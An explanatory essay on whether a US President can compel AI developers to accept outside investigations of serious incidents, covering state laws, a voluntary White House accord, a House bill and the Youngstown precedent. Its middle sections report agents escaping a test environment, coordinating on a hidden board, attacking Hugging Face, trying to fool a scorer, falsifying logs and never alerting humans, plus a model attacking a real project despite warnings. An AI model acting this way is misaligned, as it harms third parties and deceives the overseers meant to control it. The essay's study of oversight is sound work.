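# Can the US President require AI companies to accept outside investigations of serious incidents without a new law?

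## What is a third-party incident investigation, and does US law require one?

A third-party incident investigation is an inquiry into one AI failure by people who work neither for the company that built the system nor for the government. In the United States, these inquiries happen when the company agrees to them. As of December 2026, no federal statute requires a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI) to allow an outside investigation after an incident. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law that requires reports to state officials, and Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit from 2028. None of the three laws clearly requires an independent investigation of a particular incident.

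The question became practical in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two later investigations revealed new details of the breach, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

### Reports, audits, evaluations and investigations

A serious AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes major harm, or escapes its developer's control. Unauthorised access to someone else's computers counts, even if nobody is harmed. Outsiders can learn about such an event in several ways, and people often use the names for them loosely. Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model on a closed network. Overnight, the model finds a flaw in the server that supplies software packages, uses it to reach the open internet and copies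 records from a payroll company.

A pre-release evaluation tests what a model can do under conditions that the tester sets. An evaluation from the month before the incident might have shown that the model could find flaws of this kind, but not that this particular network had one or that nobody was watching the server at three in the morning.

An incident report is the developer's own notice to an authority. California's reporting form requires four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of the model. An official who reads the report learns that records left the payroll company, but learns only what the developer chose to write about why the monitoring failed.

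An audit checks controls on a schedule, against a standard or the company's own written rules. The company might well pass if it had a rule on monitoring test networks and staff mostly followed it, even if the rule never mentioned package servers. The audit might also come eleven months after the incident.

An investigation starts from the event and works backwards. The investigators read the logs hour by hour, question the engineers who were on shift, and rerun the model in a copy of the network to see whether it does the same thing. They can find out which alert fired and who dismissed it. They would learn very little about controls that the escape didn't involve, which is a good reason to keep audits as well. They can do none of this without access to the logs, the staff and the model.

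### What the states require

The three state laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard. They cover "frontier models", meaning broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they put the heavier duties on "large" developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They differ mainly in their deadlines and in who has to hire an auditor.

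| Law | In force | Deadline for incident reports | Outside audit | Maximum civil penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; audits and safety frameworks from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yearly, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

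The deadlines matter less than the definition of what a developer has to report. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, sets out four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- access to a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), or alteration or theft of them, without authority and with death or bodily injury as the result;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
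- loss of control of a model, where this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to draw out that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control. Illinois uses the same four-part definition of an incident.

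So the statute mostly doesn't cover a break-in at another company that injures no one and costs little to repair. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reached that conclusion about the Hugging Face breach, partly because it read the statute as excluding the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. That reading is too broad, because the statute excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Outside investigators later found that the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, so the deception clause arguably applied, provided that the episode also demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

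The developer first decides whether an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. If it decides the event does not, it files no report, and the attorney general can sue over the missing report only after learning of the event from another source, such as an employee. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they disclose a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the statute, to the attorney general or a federal authority.

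SB 53 requires little after a developer files a report. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the report and may pass it to the Governor, the Legislature or the federal government. A developer that learns more after filing may send an amended report but doesn't have to. The public cannot obtain the report under the state's records law, but from January 2027 it will get a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. SB 53 does not give the office power to demand further documents, question staff or send anyone into the company. Every frontier developer must report, but the penalty clause covers only the large ones.

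Illinois goes furthest with SB 315. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, and that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it in early July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says its audit requirement has "no analog" in California or New York law. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The audit report must cover the developer's compliance, its internal controls, the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and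 the attorney general. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

These are serious terms for an audit, but the audit covers only compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, as the clause quoted in DLA Piper (2026) shows. A safety framework is the developer's own published account of how it handles catastrophic risk.

### Does any of this amount to a duty to accept an investigation?

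Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face breach. They made the argument in a *Guardian* article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the breach did so with OpenAI's consent. None of the three state laws clearly mandates an independent investigation after an incident, although two provisions come closer than the others.

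California and Illinois both require large developers to describe, in a framework, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents and how they use third parties to assess risk. Both states also penalise a developer that fails to follow its own framework. A company that promised in its framework to commission an outside investigation after every escape would therefore have a legal duty to do so. But companies choose what their frameworks say, and a careful lawyer would advise against making that promise. A company that did make it could later change the framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

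The Illinois audit could also examine how a company responded to an incident. The framework covers incident response, so an auditor could check whether the company followed its own procedure after a given event. But the audit takes place once a year rather than being triggered by an incident, and the developer picks the firm that does it. A company can also follow its procedure exactly without anybody finding out why the model escaped the company's control.

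California added two laws in autumn 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the state's new legislation as creating a validation process for AI auditors. Validation determines who is qualified to audit, but Crowell & Moring mentions no separate duty for companies to admit a validated auditor after an incident.

State officials can still open their own inquiries. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) notes an official investigation by Alabama in a summary labeled as AI-generated, and Arnold and Llerena mention interest from several attorneys general. Such inquiries are government investigations under general law, and the officials who run them do not have to bring in outside technical experts or publish their findings.

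California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules if the federal reporting standards are at least equivalent. A developer that opts in then complies with state law by meeting the federal standard and violates state law by failing to meet that standard. Federal agencies can often issue guidance without new legislation, so an agency acting on a presidential directive could write an incident-reporting standard that would not be binding by itself but would gain legal force in California. However, the state must agree, developers must opt in and can withdraw, and the provision covers only reporting. Illinois has a similar arrangement but also requires the federal regime to mandate third-party audits at least as rigorous as its own.

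### The White House Accord

The federal government's main response so far is a voluntary one. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the term the administration now uses for AI). NDTV Profit (2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring sets out four layers of control that the signatories agreed to adopt:

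- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and that stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work, and fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate properly;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

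The Accord has no legal force. The President called the approach "self-policing", and on legislation the document suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

The auditor's role extends to incidents only indirectly, on Crowell & Moring's account. An escape is strong evidence that a control failed, and a conscientious auditor would want to look at it. But the clause concerns the operation of controls in general. No event triggers the auditor's work, the auditor has no stated right to logs or staff, and the internal team is responsible for fixing problems. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, with no mention of reporting to the government or the public. If a signatory's model broke into another firm, the company could decline an outside investigation without breaching the Accord.

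The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and they could use those meetings to make access to incidents part of the auditor's job. Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns of their own. On 4 October, the President announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials. Its announced tasks are to coordinate, consult and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

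### What Congress would add

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of 23 July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that its sponsors drew it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, and that it would introduce audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. Developers would also have 72 hours to report a loss of control to the Commerce Department. The bill's most useful change for incidents is that this duty would not depend on a death, an injury or a minimum dollar loss. An escape like the one in July would very probably have to be reported. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

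However, the bill as introduced does not give the department power to investigate, such as by issuing subpoenas or demanding documents. The department would therefore receive more reports than California does but have about as little ability to question them. The bill would also override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including the Illinois audit duty.

It has not become law. In late October, Crowell & Moring still described Congress as considering it. By 1 December the outgoing Congress was in its last weeks, with Democrats due to take control of the House in January, according to Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'*. Any bill that has not passed before the new Congress begins will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Critics of a competing bill, the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, see it as aimed far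 more at limiting AI regulation than at regulating AI, according to Common Dreams.

### The two demands of 2026

Two groups have asked for something closer to an actual investigation, and they addressed different branches of government.

On 30 July 2026, fifteen people, most of them from AI policy and safety organisations, wrote to President Trump about the Hugging Face breach. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI led the effort. The signatories urged the administration to open an investigation "with the support of independent auditors" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They wanted it to establish how the breach occurred, whether existing safeguards and reporting mechanisms were adequate, and how to prevent a repeat. They also wanted the findings to inform further executive action, building on Executive Order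 14409 of 2 June, which had set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine models before release.

MacKenzie's press release, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, calls this an "independent investigation". The letter describes something more modest, a government inquiry with outside help. It doesn't specify who would choose the auditors, what they could see, or whether they could publish conclusions that the administration disliked. It also doesn't name a legal power or explain what the administration should have done if OpenAI had given the auditors a slide presentation and refused everything else.

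Arnold and Llerena start from that problem. Arnold had already said at an event on 24 August that voluntary company reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting and the ability to investigate serious incidents, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center*. In their *Guardian* article, he and Llerena propose a federal body modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. It would have the authority to compel documents and testimony, and the staff and money to examine the AI systems involved. It could also work with third-party experts such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and that examined the July breach.

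Arnold and Llerena expect developers to object, so they include limits. An investigation would open only on a clear trigger and would stay within the incident. A statute would protect certain confidential information. One agency could have priority, so that a company did not face several overlapping inquiries into the same incident. Some of these limits, such as the triggers and the rule about which agency goes first, look like ordinary administrative design that a President could order without a new law. Arnold and Llerena nonetheless address the whole plan to Congress, which they need most for the power to compel evidence. The July signatories wanted the President to act at once, so the remaining question is which existing statute, if any, would make a developer hand over its records.

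## What were outside investigators allowed to see after the 2026 incidents?

After the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices and reviewed about 1,300 records of what its agents had done. OpenAI chose the organisations they came from, set the dates they could examine, agreed seven questions with them, and could remove non-public information from their report. Anthropic offered wider terms in September 2026, after incidents of its own. Both companies could have refused to let outsiders investigate.

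### The breach

In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a separate running copy of a model. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back hidden data as proof. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw did not allow a break-in. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat and came across other agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from them. From 8 July they used a shared message board. On 10 July one agent found working credentials for Hugging Face, and the next day hundreds joined an attack on the company's systems. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

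The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible for the attack, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. OpenAI announced its discovery on 21 July. It had missed earlier signs, which Representative Greg Casar (2026) lists in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: a first breach of the company's internet boundary on 26 May and security alerts on 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI paused some evaluations after the July alert and approved a restart on 7 July, the day the runs that led to the attack began.

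### What the investigators found

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models to analyse the data.

They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Once it was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. No agent alerted a human, and a search of all the records found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so.

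The investigation also changed the accepted account of the agents' motive. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Earlier reports, including The Decoder's, had said that the agents were stealing the test answers. The agents had already worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they believed that the scorer would read their logs and fail them for using the wrong method, a check that OpenAI was not running.

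In at least 96 of the agents' logs, about 7%, an agent had falsified the record of a command it ran, which affects how far anyone can trust the evidence. Every example the investigators found was a small and fairly obvious test of the technique. They saw no sign of an agent using it to hide something important, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

### Three visits and a growing dataset

OpenAI first invited the team for two days, then invited them back twice and gave them more of the record each time. They worked mainly from a copy of the message board and a set of transcripts. Each transcript recorded a single agent's actions and written reasoning, though most had small gaps.

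| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Share of relevant activity in the transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 280 | About 150,000; all 1.2 million late on the last day | Not known |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A little over 90% |

The percentages come from a test on the second visit, when the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated the coverage at about 30%. It then assembled a fuller set, using a search similar to one the investigators had proposed.

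When the investigators ran the test again on their third visit, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the probable author of six more. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. The transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the board's activity, because some stopped early and others had gaps.

If OpenAI had closed the inquiry after the second visit, the public report would have been based on about a third of the relevant activity. The investigators would have said so, since their draft of 7 August already warned that important events might be missing. But they would not have known about the falsified records, which they discovered on the third visit. Cotra told the New York Times, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they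 did not understand how the agents had organised themselves until the last day.

OpenAI holding back data does not fully explain the delay. On 3 August the investigators asked for a broader dataset but said they would go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI took that option, saying that the full set would take substantial extra time to reconstruct. Its own inquiry was still running. OpenAI nevertheless produced something close to the full set within two weeks.

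### What OpenAI kept outside the inquiry

OpenAI defined the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July. OpenAI had moved to a fresh copy of the affected server that day, which by its account erased the earlier messages. Press accounts usually give the period as a single week, such as 7 to 13 July in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), which is close to what the investigators could see in practice.

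The inquiry therefore did not cover two large parts of what happened. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. After 13 July, agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and by 19 July they had administrator rights on a cluster of its computers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on the same day as the outside report, describes events before and after the attack. The company also hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. But the outside team had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

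The seven questions were narrow too. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself had contributed, which OpenAI asked to include. Six of the seven resembled questions in a proposal METR had published in July, but the agreement left out three others from that proposal: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The parties also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. As a result, the report contains very little about the company's conduct, although it explains the agents' behaviour in great detail.

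The investigators could not run the unreleased research model, called the "highly-persistent internal model" by OpenAI, that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. There was an obvious safety reason to lock away a model that had just led a mass break-in. But as a result, the investigators could read what the agents had written but could not rerun the episode and change one condition at a time.

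A later case gives some idea of what they missed. In July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* summarises the analyses that both organisations published on 23 October. Anthropic restarted the model from one point in the original transcript, and it launched the attack in 83% of the runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The institute repeatedly told the model that its targets were real people with no connection to the test, and the model often carried on. Nobody could have told from the original transcript alone whether the attack was a fluke or whether most models would have done the same in that position. But neither organisation was an outsider, since Anthropic had built the model and the institute had run the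 test.

### Who decided what the public could read

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove anything else that was not already public. Their private report contained more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited them to thirty in the public one, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures, such as the size of the agents' budgets, and some context on how the main model had been trained and used.

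To guard against misleading cuts, the team stated at the top of the report that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers can't recover the missing material, but they can tell whether the team thought it mattered.

OpenAI's comments went beyond confidential material. In response, the investigators corrected errors and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stand by their substantive claims, but say in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They were candid to disclose this, but it is probably more troubling than any of the deletions, because readers can't tell which sentences would have been blunter.

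### The critics and the replies

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI with bringing in respected researchers but object that the company, which had a financial interest, decided who investigated, what they saw and what would happen next. Casar was harsher. When OpenAI answered his earlier questions partly by pointing to the outside report, he replied that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was not the public release of logs he had asked for. He said he still did not know, among other things, whether staff had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, what had become of the stolen credentials and data, or whether OpenAI had told any government agency about the incident. The seven questions did not cover those points.

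Some of the criticism came from the investigators' own side. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the Times that the inquiry had covered a small part of events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, said intellectual property did not justify such tight terms, because outsiders already inspect nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers care about it just as much.

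OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had invited the researchers in and supported publication, and that the collaboration set "an important precedent for the industry". The investigators largely agreed, describing OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and praising the company's willingness to share more data when they asked. They spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. But Cotra said publicly that nobody should have to rely on companies to volunteer this kind of access, as Jackson and Ford report.

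Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI on 9 September whether it had denied the investigators any information they requested. Their report partly answers this question. OpenAI eventually provided most of what they wanted within the agreed scope, and the serious restrictions came from the scope itself. Among the questions it left out was whether the July attack belonged to a wider pattern. Blumenthal's letter shows why that omission mattered. By the time he wrote, other researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI chose not to disclose that episode until Reuters made it public.

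### Limits of time, staff and method

The investigation had other weaknesses that almost any team would have struggled to avoid. There were about 1,300 transcripts, and a single one often ran to millions of tokens (a token is a short piece of text, usually a word or part of one). Three people could not have read them all in six days, or even six months. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents, and Greenblatt jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model that about 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on.

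One AI analyst overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk told the Times that the main problem was credulity, because the analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The first analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst reviewing the case suggested that the first had been too severe, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the plan. The investigators found no proof that the analysts had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie.

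More time and more people would have helped. The investigators thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they also said a comparable inquiry without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. OpenAI can fairly be blamed for the six days, but somebody had to choose between speed and thoroughness. Jackson and Ford, who criticise the short visits, also argue that findings must arrive quickly enough to prevent the next incident.

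The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. When OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents already had administrator rights and could have altered it, though the investigators thought it unlikely that they had.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic began checking its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and announced on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, in which a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. In August, before METR's outside inquiry had reported anything, Anthropic was assembling transcripts for it and noticed a set that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic,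 2026) says that the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 9 September, is broader than OpenAI's on every point the Straits Times describes. It runs for eight weeks and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with METR's staff. METR may also look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it could check whether the incidents were part of a pattern. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, picked its own investigator, and the work can continue past eight weeks only if both Anthropic and METR agree.

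METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents by early December. On 5 November it published a report on how fast Anthropic's AI development was speeding up, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this work is separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents. The report still suggests that investigators can have wide access and be unable to show the public the full basis for their conclusions. METR had about 11 weeks of internal data, interviewed employees and called its access to internal data "unprecedented". It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely it could explain its estimates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder,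 accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors speed up too.

Both companies have also promised outsiders continuing access. In an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer on a continuing basis. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). An evaluator already in place in late May might have heard about the first message boards while the records still existed, and would not have needed an invitation after the attack. In a November post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown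 Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that the embedded evaluators are separate from METR's research on the pace of development, but he did not say whether any had started work. Both pledges are voluntary, so either company can narrow or drop its own.

### Which limits could a legal duty have removed?

A legal duty to accept an investigation would have made the most difference to scope. If the law had defined the inquiry by the incident and its causes, investigators could have examined everything from the first breach in May to the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure in July, as well as the company's safeguards and repairs. OpenAI could not have chosen the investigators on its own or decided whether they came back for a third visit. The investigators would also have had less reason to soften their wording for fear of losing access next time.

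A law could also let an official or a court settle disputes over deletions from what investigators publish. The July agreement left the final decision to OpenAI. Any sensible law would still allow some deletions, because a full account of a break-in can help someone repeat it. A law could also give investigators supervised use of the model involved, if the company had kept a copy and could run it safely.

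The duty would have done less to get investigators the data sooner, because OpenAI needed time to reconstruct the records and a deadline would not have made them much easier to find. A legal order also could not have shortened the transcripts, made the AI analysts more sceptical or increased the small number of people qualified to do this work. It could have compelled OpenAI's engineers to answer questions, but perhaps not to volunteer information nobody had thought to ask for.

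OpenAI erased messages on 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face. A duty to preserve evidence could have saved them, but only if it applied as soon as the company found a security fault in one of its own servers.

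## When does a presidential directive bind a private company?

A presidential directive is an order to federal agencies. It binds a private company only if an agency already has a legal power over that company and the President tells the agency to use it. If the President ordered frontier developers to admit outside investigators without citing such a power, a court would probably refuse to enforce the order.

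The White House came close to issuing a command with no clear law behind it in October 2026. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* says Anthropic had told the State Department that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website. The Super Intelligence Force responded that reporting such incidents and repairing the damage was a national security duty, not a choice, and that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). But the Force named no penalties, as RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* notes. A developer that ignored the statement would have angered officials in Washington, but it is hard to say which federal law it would have broken.

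Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said on 17 October that the public wanted to know the government was "requiring frontier labs" to address harms. The task force was then only considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). On 3 December the companies that had signed the White House Accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reports in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Their commitment is still a promise, though with a firmer date than the Accord contained.

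### Where the power has to come from

*Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service guide, explains that an executive order has legal force only if it draws on the President's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on powers Congress has delegated to him. The same rule applies to memoranda and proclamations.

Orders about the government's own conduct pass this test easily. President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 telling agencies to use the term "super intelligence" imposes no obligations on private parties and has no penalty clause, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The President later posted that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term to be "THE ENEMY", but companies can legally keep using it.

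The leading case on orders that reach further is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, a few hours before the steelworkers' union was due to begin a national strike. He believed a stoppage would endanger troops in the field. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three.

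Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, held that the President's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself". Truman's lawyers pointed to no statute that authorised the seizure. Black also rejected the argument that the President could order it as commander in chief, because keeping labour disputes from stopping production was a job for lawmakers. In Black's view, Truman's order was in effect a statute, because it set a policy, laid down rules of conduct and authorised an official to issue more rules.

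Truman's order let Sawyer act through any "public or private instrumentalities or persons" he chose, much as a modern order might let the Commerce Department use outside experts to investigate AI incidents. This did not make the order lawful, because a President cannot delegate a power he lacks. A President who relies on a statute must also meet its conditions. The Defense Production Act already gave Truman a way to take property, but the government considered its procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

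### Jackson's three categories

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion that courts still use to decide whether a President may act. He judged presidential power by what Congress had done about the subject. In the text published by Open Casebook, a library of legal teaching texts, the President's authority is "at its maximum" when Congress has authorised him to act, falls into a "zone of twilight" when Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, and is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will.

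Suppose a model escapes from a test network, as happened in July, and the President orders the developer to admit investigators from an approved list. That order could fall into any of the three categories, depending on which statute the President cites.

The President's legal position is strongest when a statute already lets an agency demand records or testimony from this kind of company. The company could still dispute the limits of that power, for instance by arguing that Congress gave access to government officials and not to private experts.

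If no statute covers the demand, the President would have to rely on his general responsibility for national security. The government could point out that Congress has passed nothing on frontier AI incidents, so the order would not contradict any decision by Congress, and that reading a company's logs is much milder than taking over its factories. Both points are fair, but the Supreme Court refused to extend the President's military powers to domestic steel mills during a war, so the government would struggle to justify using them to demand access to a software company's private records.

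A presidential order is weakest when it contradicts a choice Congress has made. Jackson put Truman's seizure in this category, according to the Robert H. Jackson Center's *Supreme Court Opinions October Term 1951*. In 1947 Congress had considered letting the government seize plants in labour emergencies but rejected the idea in favour of mediation, boards of inquiry and public reports.

Congress has made no comparable choice about AI investigations. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would require incident reports but give the Commerce Department no subpoena power, has not become law, and a court can infer little about what Congress wants from a bill that expires before it passes. Passing the bill could weaken the President's position, because a developer could then argue that Congress had considered AI incidents and chosen to require only reports. A clause preserving agencies' other powers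 would answer most of that argument.

### How courts read old statutes

Most of the laws a President could cite are much older than frontier AI. Two recent developments in the Supreme Court make it harder to use old laws for new purposes.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the 40-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. They may still find the agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the law and has held it ever since. If the Commerce Department announced in 2027 that a 1950 statute covered AI investigations, its reading would meet neither condition. Under *Loper Bright*, a broadly worded old law can still cover new technology, and where Congress has expressly left a decision to an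 agency, judges must respect that delegation within its limits.

The major questions doctrine could cause the government more trouble. Judges who apply it assume that Congress would not grant a highly consequential power in vague language, so they look for clear authorisation. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the 1977 emergency statute President Trump had used to impose tariffs did not authorise them. Chief Justice John Roberts applied the doctrine to the President's own decision and found no exception for emergency statutes, but only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, because its long list of powers did not include taxation.

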